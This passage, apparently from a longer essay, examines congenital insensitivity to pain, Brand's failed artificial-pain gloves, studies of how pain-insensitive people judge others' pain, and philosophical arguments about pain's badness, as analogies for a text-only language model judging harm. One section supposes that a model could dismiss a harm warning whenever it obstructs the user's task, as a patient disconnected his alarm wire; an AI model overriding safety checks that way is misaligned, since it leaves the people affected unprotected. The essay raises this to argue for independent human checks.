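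The evidence best supports the view, then, that adults of normal intellect develop hidden fractures, worn joints and neglected infections because no pain alerts them to the damage. The lack of pain as a deterrent better explains self-injury and some of the risk-taking. But people with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) lack both the warning and the deterrent, so their medical histories can't fully separate the two effects.

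The evidence is also limited. Doctors mostly write about patients who come to them with injuries. Some of these patients have intellectual disabilities or are hyperactive, and either could lead to accidents even in someone who feels pain. There seems to be no controlled study of how people with congenital insensitivity to pain learn to avoid harm. An experiment could test whether they have difficulty with avoidance in general by measuring how quickly they learn to avoid something else unpleasant, such as losing money.

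Experiments on healthy people suggest that people learn especially well from pain. In *Neural underpinnings of preferential pain learning and the modulatory role of fear*, volunteers learned which signals came before painful heat and which came before a tone they found equally unpleasant. They learned the signals for pain more strongly, and the difference was bigger in those who were more afraid of pain. If the same is true outside the laboratory, someone with CIP learns less from a scolding or a loud alarm than other people learn from pain, even if they find it just as unpleasant.

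### Brand's artificial pain

Brand's attempt to build a substitute for pain came closer than any medical history to testing the difference between noticing damage and being deterred by it. He had spent much of his career treating leprosy, which destroys nerves near the skin. The International Leprosy Association credits him with the idea that people with leprosy lose fingers and toes because they no longer feel the pain that would alert them to injury, not because the disease makes their flesh decay. Leprosy takes years to destroy sensation, so most of his patients, unlike people with CIP, would have remembered pain.

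At a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, Brand's team tried to give patients who couldn't feel pain a warning that didn't hurt. Engineers at Louisiana State University made pressure and temperature sensors smaller than a shirt button, and the team built them into gloves and socks. A device like a hearing aid hummed at normal pressures, buzzed at slightly dangerous ones and made a piercing sound when the danger was serious.

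The patients heard the alarm but often carried on. Someone turning a screwdriver too hard would decide the glove was giving another false signal, and keep turning. Blinking lights worked no better. The team then replaced the sound with an electric shock to the armpit, a warm part of the body where leprosy usually leaves the nerves intact. The shock hurt, but Brand and Yancey report that patients saw it as a punishment for breaking rules rather than a sensation from the hand in danger.

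The project had taken five years and more than a million dollars when Brand gave up hope for it. He was watching Charles, one of his most conscientious volunteers, try to loosen a rusty bolt on a motorcycle engine. Charles pushed hard on the wrench, got a shock and jerked back. He considered the problem, then reached into his shirt and disconnected a wire. He forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire.

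Charles knew about the danger and found the signal painful, but the device still did not protect his hand. He reconnected the wire, which suggests that he wanted protection in general, just not from this bolt. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains this kind of choice as a conflict between present and future, because stopping is inconvenient now and the injury comes later. On this view, natural pain protects people partly because they can't switch it off whenever their plans seem more important. To protect someone, a signal must also motivate them to avoid harm. According to *Pain, decisions, and actions*, people with pain asymbolia feel pain but have little motivation to avoid it, and they often have severe injuries too.

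But the device was a poor test of whether only real pain can protect people. Its sensors cost about $450 each and wore out after a few hundred uses, and short circuits set off false alarms, so patients were sometimes right to ignore it. Brand's account also relies on his memories, and he doesn't say how many patients overrode the warnings or how often.

Another of Brand's projects succeeded without relying on pain. People with diabetes can lose the feeling in their feet and walk on open sores. Brand persuaded John Davidson, a sceptical diabetes specialist in Atlanta, to look into this. Davidson hired a foot specialist and had every patient take off their shoes and socks at each visit. He discovered that 150 of his patients had had amputations in the previous year, mostly without his clinic knowing. According to Brand and Yancey, the inspections soon halved the amputation rate. This is a before-and-after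 comparison at a single clinic, so other changes may have contributed, but the effect is large for such a simple measure.

The two projects differed in who could ignore the warning. Charles controlled the wire and wanted to loosen the bolt, whereas the foot specialist in Atlanta had nothing to gain from overlooking a sore. The boy whom Abdel-bari and colleagues treated also didn't have to notice his own fevers, because he wore a sensor under his arm that sent his temperature to his parents' phone. His parents found it useful, though the researchers had no data of their own to confirm this.

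### Protecting someone else's body

When a language model gives advice, the injuries it should help prevent happen to other people. This removes part of the problem that people with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) face, since even a carer who feels pain usually learns of someone else's injury from a complaint. The parents of a child with CIP can't rely on complaints, so they protect her by checking her feet every evening.

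Those parents are probably a better comparison for the model than their child is. They show that someone can do a good deal to protect another person without any signal of pain from either body, using knowledge of what nails and hot pans do. But most of them have felt pain themselves, and they love the child. Their success doesn't show how well a carer would do without those advantages. (How people with CIP respond to pain in others is a separate question from how they look after themselves.)

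The model would also need to check for injuries without waiting for a complaint. The runner in the opening section mentioned the ache in one shin, but Davidson's patients came in to discuss their insulin and didn't mention the sores they were walking on. To prevent an amputation, a model answering their messages would have to ask them to take off their socks and check their feet.

Learning from mistakes would be harder for the model than it was for Pete. He learned his limits by injuring himself and seeing the results, sometimes months later. If someone asks a model about a sore ankle and its answer is that running is fine, the conversation usually ends there, and the model gets no report of any fracture. For it to learn from the mistake, its developers would have to follow up with the user and train it on what happened.

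A model that has to complete a task and watch for harm at the same time could fail as Charles did with the wire. If it can decide that a warning doesn't apply, it may do so whenever the warning gets in the way of what the user asked for. Charles did this even though his own hand was at risk, and a model wouldn't have that reason to stop. The Atlanta clinic's experience suggests giving the check to someone else. For example, a hospital could send every message that mentions numb feet to a nurse, whether or not the model thinks it is urgent.

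## How people who cannot feel pain judge the pain of others

People with CIP see others wince and limp, and hear which injuries hurt most. A text-only model gets only the written part of this evidence, but it has much the same task of judging how badly someone else is hurting without any pain of its own to go by. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the French neurologist Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues tested how well people with CIP can do this.

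### Sentences, faces and accidents

Twelve people with CIP, who had felt no pain anywhere in the body since birth, took part in the study, along with a large comparison group who feel pain normally. None of the twelve grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked and pinched them, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 °C to their limbs and faces. *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post about the study, describes the tests in detail.

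In one task that used only words, participants read descriptions of painful situations and rated how painful each would be, from 1 to 10, for themselves and for someone else. The situations ranged from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the comparison group's, so they had learned the usual ranking of pains without having felt any.

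In another task, participants looked at people's facial expressions and judged whether each person was in pain. The patients were about as likely as the other participants to see pain in a face.

The patients had more trouble with video clips of accidents from the website Stupidvideos.com. A gymnast fell from the horizontal bar, a boxer badly strained an ankle, and a woman fell forward on a treadmill. Viewers couldn't see the injured people's faces or hear them cry out. Participants again rated the pain from 1 to 10. The patients' ratings were significantly lower than the comparison group's and varied more, and the patients found the clips less upsetting.

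The missing faces and cries can't be the whole explanation, because the written descriptions had none either. But the descriptions gave other clues. Most people have heard that having a tooth drilled is agony, and the words "without a painkiller" make the answer obvious. Nobody had told the patients how much the gymnast's fall hurt, so they had to work it out from the height of the bar and the way the gymnast landed.

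These results are roughly the opposite of those for colour. Blind adults did better with invented objects than with some familiar ones, whereas people with CIP knew how much familiar injuries hurt but did worse when they had to judge a particular accident. The tasks are not equivalent, since the blind adults judged whether two invented objects' colours would match, while the people with CIP estimated an amount of pain from the clips. Even so, the difference in results makes the colour findings weaker evidence about harm, because judging harm often requires estimating an amount.

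Judging pain in the clips was still easier than it often is in life, because the researchers asked for a pain rating each time. The patients were therefore using elicited knowledge, as described in the opening section. The experiment didn't test whether they would have thought about the gymnast's pain without being asked.

### Empathy made a difference, but only for the patients

Participants also filled in a questionnaire about emotional empathy, meaning how readily they feel what others feel. Patients who scored higher saw more pain in both the faces and the clips, but the comparison group showed no such link.

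*Empathie et douleur* (Danziger, 2013), a review for doctors and nurses who treat children, reports that patients with low empathy clearly underestimated the pain in the clips, while those with high empathy judged it correctly. "Correctly" presumably means that they agreed with the comparison group, since the people in the clips do not seem to have been asked how much pain they felt.

One explanation is that people who feel pain get a rough sense of an injury's severity without trying, so their level of empathy matters little. People with CIP have to make an effort to imagine it, and the more empathic among them may try harder. The more empathic patients may also have spent years asking friends what things feel like, in which case the extra knowledge helped them. With only twelve patients, the study can't separate these possibilities, and the strength of the link is also uncertain.

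### People who feel pain also misjudge it

The comparison group, people who can feel pain, is an imperfect standard. In one study described in Danziger's review, emergency patients rated their pain at 7.7 out of 10 on average, while the nurses about to treat them rated it at 4.2. Another study covered 738 people who saw a general practitioner about pain. In 37 per cent of cases, the doctor's estimate was more than 20 points below the patient's on a 100-point scale. Some patients may exaggerate, but their own rating is usually the best measure available.

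The errors tend to be largest when the pain is severe and has no visible cause. In one experiment, hospital doctors read case descriptions of people with back pain and sciatica, which included each patient's pain rating. When the pain was severe and the scan showed no slipped disc, the doctors' estimates fell well below that rating. The doctors had presumably felt pain themselves, yet a program that used the patient's rating as its estimate would have come closer to it.

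Judgments of pain also depend on who the patient is. In an Israeli hospital, Jewish doctors and midwives underestimated the pain of Bedouin women in labour much more than that of Jewish women, although both groups reported similar pain. Familiarity with other people's pain can make someone better or worse at judging it. Relatives of people with chronic pain were better than a comparison group at reading pain in strangers' faces, whereas physiotherapists who treated such patients clearly underestimated it. Danziger wonders whether medical staff, in trying to be objective, come to act in their work as though they were insensitive to pain.

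Having felt pain therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will judge it well. But the patients' low ratings of the accidents are just as worrying despite these findings. If people who feel pain already tend to underestimate it in others, someone who gives even lower ratings is probably less accurate.

### Mirroring and inference

Researchers have two main accounts of how people understand someone else's pain. On the mirroring account, seeing an injury automatically triggers some of the same brain processes in the observer as being injured would, which gives them a sense of what the other person feels. The idea grew out of the discovery of "mirror neurons", brain cells that are active both when an animal makes a movement and when it sees another animal make it.

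Some evidence for mirroring is specific to the muscle being hurt. Danziger's review describes an experiment in which volunteers watched a needle go into a muscle in someone else's hand while researchers measured how readily the same muscle in the volunteers' own hands responded to signals from the brain. The muscle became less responsive, and the drop was larger when volunteers thought the other person felt more pain. There was no such drop when the needle went into a different muscle or a tomato.

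On the inference account, people work out what someone is feeling from the situation and from what they know about that person and people in general. Having felt the same thing helps but isn't essential. This account can more easily explain why reactions to pain depend so much on the observer. For instance, brain regions linked to the unpleasantness of pain responded much less in acupuncturists than in other doctors when both groups watched needles going into a patient.

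If people judge pain by mirroring it, those with CIP should judge it badly whenever they can't rely on what they have been told, and their brains should respond less to the sight of an injury. But they should be able to do well if people judge pain by inference, as long as they have enough information and make the effort. In the 2006 results, the low ratings for the clips fit the mirroring account, while the good results on faces and the success of the more empathic patients are easier to explain by inference.

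In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 people who can. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La capacité d’empathie active des circuits spécifiques*, the participants looked at photographs of injuries, such as a finger caught in a door or hit by a hammer, and of faces showing pain.

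According to CORDIS's *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy*, the researchers expected the patients to show less activity than usual in two regions, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex. Both regions respond when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain, and this overlap was the main evidence for mirroring in the brain. But the patients' responses there were normal. Since they had no pain of their own to replay, the activity must have had some other source.

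The researchers also expected patients to rely on regions along the midline of the brain that people use when they take someone else's perspective. The results fitted this prediction better. More empathic patients showed stronger responses in two of these regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex for the injured fingers and the posterior cingulate cortex for the faces. The people who feel pain showed no such pattern, just as their empathy scores had not predicted their ratings in 2006.

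Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, explains that Danziger's team attributed the patients' normal responses to how upsetting the scenes were. Grief and being left out by others also involve the insula and mid-cingulate cortex, so the patients might have drawn on their own emotional pain. However, in people who feel pain, more activity in these regions went with more physical arousal, while in the patients it did not. The patients may have understood that the hammer hurt without their own bodies reacting in the usual way.

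The scans have the same limitation as the pain ratings, because the researchers told everyone to imagine how the person in the picture felt. Patients who respond normally after that instruction might not respond normally to a stranger's accident in the street.

*The Anatomy of Suffering* describes people with CIP as having blunted responses to other people's pain, while *Pain suffering and the self* describes them as distressed by pictures of injured bodies. Both descriptions can be true, since people with CIP could find an injury upsetting, but less so than other people do.

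### Dulling pain in people who can feel it

People with CIP have had their whole lives to find other ways of understanding pain, and their brains may have developed differently as a result. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* gives this possibility as a reason to study people who normally feel pain and to change how much of it they feel. If mirroring is right, reducing someone's own pain should also reduce their response to pain in others. Hypnosis that reduced people's own pain also reduced their brain responses to the pain of others.

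The best-known experiments of this kind use a placebo. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues in Vienna gave volunteers an inert pill they believed was a strong painkiller. The volunteers then felt less pain from electric shocks, judged another person's shocks to be less painful, and found watching them less unpleasant. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, largely undid these effects. This suggests that the opioid system affects both a person's own pain and their response to someone else's.

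But the volunteers also believed the other person had taken no painkiller, so the effect could have come partly from their beliefs about the pill. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to remove this problem in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*. Thirty-five people took naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, and the researchers told them both pills were meant to improve the quality of a brain scan. The participants then received electric shocks and watched an actor who appeared to receive them too.

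The volunteers rated their own pain slightly lower on naltrexone, although the researchers had expected the drug to make the shocks hurt more. They also found it slightly less unpleasant to see the actor in pain, but their estimates of how much the shocks hurt the actor did not change detectably. So how bad people felt about someone's pain could change while their judgement of how much it hurt stayed about the same.

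The distinction is useful for the question about models, but this experiment is modest evidence for it. It was too small to reliably detect a slight change in the estimates. The estimates were also easy to make, because the volunteers saw the actor's pained face and a coloured symbol that showed whether the shock was painful. People with CIP had also done well with faces. A harder test would have used something like the silent accidents.

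*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* reports an experiment that used injuries closer to everyday ones. The researchers put a placebo gel on the right hands of 45 people, who then felt less pain in that hand than in the left. The participants then looked at pictures of painful injuries to other people's left and right hands. If people understand an injury by mirroring it in the matching part of their own body, the injuries to right hands should have seemed less painful. They did not, and the brain scans showed no effect of the gel either. The researchers had published their predictions in advance, which makes the null result more informative.

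Braunstein and colleagues say that the Vienna placebo experiments all come from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated. Elsewhere, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Science report in *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, an area involved in bodily sensation, when people responded to someone else's pain. This is hard to reconcile with the result for the gel.

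Ordinary painkillers may have a similar effect. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes an experiment in which students took either 1,000 milligrams of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo, then heard short blasts of loud noise. Those who took acetaminophen found the noise less unpleasant, expected other students to find it less unpleasant too, and felt less concern for them.

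Paracetamol's effect on empathy may have little to do with pain. The blasts of noise in the experiment were unpleasant but didn't injure anyone. *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that the drug also reduces people's tendency to share in others' happiness. If paracetamol dulls emotion in general, its effect on empathy gives little support to the idea that people understand others' pain by replaying their own.

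Volunteers given these treatments still differ from people with CIP because they remember being in pain. If a painkiller lowers their estimate of someone else's pain, that suggests they base the estimate on what they feel at the time. A person who has never felt pain might learn to judge it in another way, as the more empathic patients seem to have done.

### Brain activity that isn't specific to pain

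The argument about mirroring depends heavily on what activity in the insula and cingulate cortex means. Neuroscientists often group these regions with the thalamus and a few others as the "pain matrix", because they reliably respond when something hurts. In *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals* (2016), Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues tested whether these regions respond only to pain.

The researchers scanned two people with the SCN9A form of CIP and four people of similar age who feel pain, while pressing a tip 0.2 millimetres wide against the back of the right hand 24 times. Both groups felt the pressure about equally, rating it 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The four who feel pain rated its painfulness at 3.2 on average, while the two with CIP felt no pain. Yet the pain matrix responded in both people with CIP, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in any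 of the regions they compared.

Salomons and colleagues concluded that the brain activity reflects how strongly something stands out, whether or not it hurts. A sharp poke stands out, and so does the sight of a hammer coming down on someone's finger. If they are right, similar activity in both cases is weak evidence that the observer is replaying pain. Their conclusion would also explain why Danziger's patients had normal scans, but it would make those scans weaker evidence that the patients had grasped what the injured person felt.

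The neuroscientist Tor Wager was unconvinced. He told Scientific American that the researchers hadn't isolated pain-related activity in the people who could feel pain (*The Battle over Pain in the Brain*). He said they should have gradually increased the strength of the stimulus and compared how activity changed in each group. He thinks particular patterns of activity within these regions may be specific to pain even if the regions are not. The experiment also had only six participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

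Other findings make it unlikely that activity in these regions as a whole is a reliable sign of pain. Timmers, Park and colleagues note in *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* (2018) that a similar network responds when people empathise with distress unrelated to pain. Conversely, *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone with severe damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala who still felt pain and suffered from it, at times more than expected.

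Wager's point about patterns may even support the idea that people who cannot feel pain can understand it in others by inference. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* argues that the brain represents felt and observed pain in distinguishable ways, and that observed pain may depend on circuits people use to think about what others are thinking. But brain scans alone can't show how well someone without pain understands it, and the ratings of the gymnast and the boxer remain better evidence of that.

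### What the patients could draw on

The patients who judged the accidents well had never felt physical pain, but people with CIP can still feel emotional pain. Someone who has lost a parent or been badly frightened knows what it is like to want an experience to stop. They can understand that a broken ankle is bad in a similar way, even if they have to guess how bad.

A text-only model that feels nothing can't make this comparison. The more empathic patients are good evidence that people can judge pain without having felt it, but much weaker evidence about a system that has never had a bad experience of any kind. It is also unclear what would replace empathy in such a system. For Danziger, empathy includes partly identifying with the person in pain and wanting to make the effort to imagine what they are going through. Developers can train a model to spend longer considering how an injury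 would feel, which might partly replace empathy, but the studies of CIP don't show whether it would be enough.

The model's one advantage is that it gets its information in words. People with CIP judged pain from written descriptions as well as anyone else, and a model has read far more accounts of toothache and broken bones than any of them. But many of the messages it receives are more like the silent clips. Someone might write that they fell off their bike yesterday and their wrist is now an odd shape, and ask for help typing a report with one hand. The message doesn't mention pain, and models tend to leave out inner states unless someone asks about them.

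Neither of Danziger's studies covers that situation. A closer test would be to show people with CIP the same accidents, ask them only to describe what happened, and count how many mention that it must have hurt.

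## Whether feeling pain teaches something about why it is bad

Danziger's patients had never felt pain, yet they rated written descriptions of painful situations much as other people do. Ratings from 1 to 10 can't show whether the patients were still missing something about why pain is bad. Philosophers have approached this problem by imagining someone who learns everything science can teach about an experience and then has it for the first time.

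### Mary and the colour red

The best-known version is about colour. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact about what happens when people see red. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains, Mary already knew all the physical truths, so the argument's conclusion is that the world is not entirely physical.

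That conclusion has little bearing on judging harm, but what Mary gains when she leaves the room is very relevant, because a text-only model is in roughly the position she was in before she left, though it knows far less.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that she gains abilities but learns no new fact. She can now recognise red on sight, remember it and imagine it, much as someone who learns to swim can do something new without discovering anything about water. Lewis also included the ability to predict one's own behaviour. In a passage that the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch quotes in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, he remarked that someone who knows the taste of Vegemite can easily predict whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

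Other philosophers, including Brian Loar and David Papineau, replied that Mary does learn a fact, but one she already knew in another form. A story by the philosopher John Perry shows how that can happen. Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realises that the bag is in his own trolley. If he had forgotten his name and heard that John Perry was making a mess, he would have gone on looking. He stops because he now thinks "I am making a mess", which describes the same situation. Similarly, Mary might have read about a certain brain state for years and only now have a new way of thinking about it.

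Both replies are disputed. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that Mary's new abilities don't settle the original dispute over whether she learned a fact, because she might have gained them by learning one. Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, denies that having a concept ever requires having had a particular experience. On his view, Mary could already think about seeing red with the same concept as everyone else. If he is right, someone who has never felt pain can mean by "pain" exactly what other people mean, but may still know less about it than they do.

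### Kahane's argument about first pain

Mørch retells the story with pain in place of colour. Mary now has CIP and knows everything about the physiology of pain. She discovers a cure, tries it on herself, and later burns her hand.

The philosopher Guy Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, asked what a person like this would learn besides what pain is like. His answer was normative knowledge, which means knowledge of what is good or bad, or of what people have reason to do. In outline, the argument runs:

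1. Someone who feels pain for the first time comes to know that it is bad in a certain way, and so why she should avoid it and not inflict it on others.
2. She could not have known this before, however much she had learned about pain.
3. Internalist theories of practical reason cannot explain how she comes to know it.
4. Those theories are therefore mistaken.

Internalists hold, roughly, that people have a reason to do something only if it serves what they want, or what they would want if they thought clearly. An internalist can say that Mary has a reason to pull her hand away because she wants the pain to stop. But Mary knew before the accident that people in pain want it to stop, and that she would too. If her reason were only that she wants the pain to stop, she should have learned nothing new about it from the burn.

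An internalist could answer that the reason itself is new, because Mary had no pain to object to before and now she does. This seems right about her own burned hand, but it is less convincing about other people's burns, which were just as bad for them before Mary was burned and which she now seems to understand better.

The first two premises are the important ones for a judge who has never felt pain, because if both are true, the judge lacks knowledge of what matters as well as of how things feel.

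Some philosophers would reject the first premise because they don't believe there are facts about good and bad to learn. David Chalmers wrote that moral facts don't force themselves on us as experiences do, so we can deny that they exist. Kahane replied, in a footnote that Mørch quotes, that pain's badness "imposes itself on us through a phenomenal property". Rachels (1998) claimed more cautiously that severe pain gives the person who feels it evidence that it is bad in some way. This claim is easier to defend because evidence can be outweighed, but it weakens the second premise because people can often get evidence for the same thing from more than one source.

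### Why people avoid pain

Mørch calls her own argument the explanatory knowledge argument. It starts from the observation that people in pain try to escape it unless they have some other reason to put up with it, such as needing to clean a wound. She argues that feeling pain explains this in a way that science cannot. The argument does not depend on any facts about good and bad.

Scientists explain the laws of chemistry by the laws of physics, but they can't explain why the most basic laws of physics hold. Mary's burn seems to give her an explanation that ends at a more satisfying point. She now sees that people avoid pain because it feels like *this*, and she has no urge to ask why that feeling would make people avoid it.

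Mørch adds a second character, Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. Mørch thinks that if Maya stepped barefoot on a sharp nail, she could immediately predict from that one experience that she and everyone else will try to avoid the feeling in future. Scientists can't discover a law of nature that way. Mørch also finds it inconceivable that terrible pain could make people seek more of it purely because of how it feels, whereas it is easy to imagine billiard balls passing through each other.

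Maya's confidence might come from evolution rather than insight. Infants seem to expect that one object can't move another without touching it, and people could have a similar built-in expectation about pain. Mørch replies that adults can imagine objects moving each other at a distance if they try, and don't feel they understand why it would be impossible. With pain, she argues, they can't imagine the alternative and feel they understand why it is impossible.

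Another doubt is harder to answer. If pain is unpleasant partly because it includes a felt urge to make it stop, then Maya has noticed that urge, and it isn't surprising that she can predict what people who have it will do. Mørch argues that Maya can pick out the feeling simply as "this", without mentioning avoidance. But she could do that even if the urge were part of the feeling.

A text-only model can predict that people will avoid pain without Maya's insight, because people have often written about avoiding it. But if Mørch is right, the model would not understand why they avoid it. That could matter when someone in pain is not trying to avoid it. Mørch considers a paralysed person who still feels pain, has tried to escape it by thinking about something else, and has given up. A learner that understood pain only as something people try to avoid might conclude that the pain was no longer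 bad for this person.

### Could someone have told her?

Kahane's second premise is doubtful if it means that Mary could not have known that pain is bad. Anyone could have told her, and she had good reason to believe them because she knew how much people will pay or risk to avoid pain. Adults with CIP can likewise know that burning someone is wrong without ever having felt the pain of a burn.

A better version of the premise is about how bad pain is. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* sets out an argument by the philosopher L. A. Paul that would support this version. Paul argues that people can't know what an experience is like unless they have had it, and that without knowing what it is like, they can't work out even roughly how good or bad it is to have. A standard example is eating durian, a fruit with a notoriously strong smell.

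The word "approximately" makes this a bold claim. It is hard to reconcile with Danziger's patients, who had presumably learned roughly how bad a dentist's drill is from people who had felt one.

In the philosophy thesis *The Moral Significance of Empathy*, Jefferson (2019) accepts that someone might learn how bad a feeling is without knowing what it is like, and describes two ways this could happen. Someone in pain can pay attention to how bad it is and tell others. Or people could draw up a list that gives a value to each kind of feeling, so that anyone who knew which feeling a person had could look up how bad it was.

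However, Jefferson argues that people often know *which* feeling someone has without knowing how bad it is. A man whose colleague is depressed may think only about the extra work this will create for him. Someone who has never had intense anxiety may be unsure how unpleasant it is. Someone who mistakenly believes that only achieving one's goals matters may conclude that anxiety is not bad in itself. Jefferson thinks that empathy, by which he means feeling something similar to what the other person feels, avoids all three problems.

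That is less of an advantage than it sounds, because to feel something similar, the man has to know how much his colleague minds being depressed and then manage to feel the same way. Jefferson acknowledges that both can be difficult. If the man gets either wrong, he will have a different feeling from his colleague's and learn how bad that one is.

Still, both of Jefferson's alternatives depend on somebody having had the feeling, because someone must learn how bad a pain is before they can tell others. If a new drug causes a sensation that nobody has described, the list will have no entry for it, but a person who has felt other pains will at least have something to compare it with.

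### Knowing that something is bad and understanding why

Philosophers disagree about whether people should take moral views from others as they take facts from a doctor or a timetable. The case for relying on others is especially strong when the question is how bad a pain is, because the person in pain has an obvious claim to know, whereas it is hard to say who the experts are on the ethics of eating meat. A midwife who has never given birth does nothing wrong by taking a woman's word for how much labour hurts. Trusting her own impression would be much worse, because medical staff often underestimate pain.

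The philosopher Alison Hills argued against relying on other people's moral judgments in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that it is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she doesn't understand why, because understanding involves being able to explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to similar cases. Hills thinks this matters because a good person does the right thing for the right reasons, and Eleanor doesn't know what those are.

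The most useful part of this for a judge of harm is the ability to apply reasons to similar cases. If a police force bought a device that made people's skin feel as if it were burning but left no mark, a learner who had only memorised that burning people is wrong might not know what to think. A learner who understood that burns are bad partly because they hurt would see that the same objection applies to the device.

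The learner in this example doesn't need to have felt a burn. The abilities that Hills describes are abilities to reason, and someone with CIP could have all of them. But when asked why the burning feeling itself is bad, a person who has been burned can appeal to how it felt, while someone who has never felt pain can only appeal to what others have told them.

### Knowledge or vividness

Perhaps Mary's burn affects her deeply without teaching her anything. A person may know for months that a famine is killing children, then see a photograph of one child and give money. The person might have learned nothing new from the photograph, but it made what they already knew vivid and moved them to act. The burn could likewise give Mary a strong wish to avoid something she already believed was bad.

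Mørch thinks that Kahane's argument may be more vulnerable to this objection than hers. Some philosophers hold that calling something bad expresses an attitude towards it, or recommends avoiding it, rather than describing a fact. They could say that Mary has gained a new attitude. It is harder to say what attitude or ability would make her feel that she now understands why people avoid pain.

The best defence of Kahane is that feeling pain for the first time can settle something a person was unsure about. In Jefferson's example of anxiety, someone who has never had a panic attack may wonder whether it would be worse than a bad headache, and having one may give her a well-founded answer. A vivid reminder of what she already believed could not have given her that answer. But this defence applies only to how bad an experience is. Mary never doubted that pain is bad, so on that point the objection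 seems correct.

Vividness can also make judgement worse. Jefferson discusses critics who compare empathy to a spotlight because it makes people care too much about whoever they are empathising with. While her hand is still throbbing, Mary might be a poor judge of whether a burn is worse than losing a friend. Feeling a pain gives people information about its severity, but they don't always use it well, as with the colonoscopy patients described earlier.

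### Does pain's badness come from the feeling or the dislike?

Feeling pain for the first time can teach someone why pain is bad only if the feeling reveals what makes it bad. Jefferson describes people who seem to be exceptions to the simplest view, that the sensation itself is bad. After a frontal lobotomy, which cuts connections in the front of the brain, some patients reported that they were in pain but that it didn't bother them. Some soldiers wounded in the Second World War also seemed not to mind their pain, perhaps because an injury meant that they might go home.

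Cases like these have led many philosophers to hold that pain is bad only because people dislike it. On this view, feeling a sensation doesn't reveal how bad it is for someone else. Jefferson points out that he could know exactly what a friend's back pain feels like and still not know how bad it is for the friend, who might mind it more or less than he would. If disliking a sensation is just wanting it to stop, a text-only model is at little disadvantage, because people write about what they want to stop and how much they would give up to stop it.

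In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, Kahane defends a view between the two. He argues that the whole state of having a sensation and disliking it is what is bad, and that it is bad because of how it feels. By dislike, he means something people consciously feel. He cites a patient with brain damage who reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. The man wanted to avoid it but couldn't describe it further, so he seems to have felt the dislike without any definite sensation of pain.

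Kahane's main argument is that if the feeling made no difference, two people could have exactly the same experience in every respect while one was in agony and the other was enjoying herself. He thinks that this makes no sense. He adds that people could also be suffering without knowing it, because they can be wrong about what they want. The first point seems very hard to deny, and the reports from lobotomy patients don't count against it. Those patients said that their pain didn't bother them, which is a reason to think that their experience as a whole was different from other people's. (Kahane also warns that philosophers tend to exaggerate these reports, since it isn't clear that the patients were completely indifferent.)

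If Kahane is right, people with CIP may be missing less than the story of Mary suggests. He compares being unpleasant to being coloured. Grief, nausea and a burn can feel quite different but all be unpleasant, just as red and green look quite different but are both colours. People with CIP can still feel grief and fear, so they resemble Hume's man who has seen every shade of blue but one, although they are missing much more than one shade. A text-only model that feels nothing resembles someone who has never seen any colour.

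In *Pain's Evils*, Swenson gives some reason to think a model could learn more than this comparison implies. He argues that a pain is more than a painful sensation and can include fear, helplessness and what the pain means to the person. A woman who has had cancer may find an ache in her hip much worse than a runner would, because she thinks the cancer has come back. A model can understand her fear partly from her belief, which is easy to put into words. It would still have to learn from others how bad it is to be afraid.

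### Knowing someone else's suffering

Kahane and Mørch ask what people learn from their own pain, but a judge of harm mostly deals with other people's. Many philosophers have hoped to show that someone who doesn't care about the suffering of others is mistaken as well as unkind. Emad Atiq argues in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue* that the mistake is a kind of ignorance.

His argument uses the idea of knowledge by acquaintance, which Bertrand Russell introduced in 1911. This is knowledge of a thing through direct awareness of it, as opposed to knowledge of truths about it. Someone with a headache is acquainted with that headache. Her doctor may know many truths about it but is not acquainted with it, even if he has had headaches just like it.

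Atiq then imagines that an observer could be directly aware of another person's pain and of that person's aversion to it. He argues that nothing about a pain marks it as belonging to one person, so the observer would experience the aversion as her own and want the pain to stop. It follows that anyone indifferent to another person's pain must lack this kind of knowledge of it.

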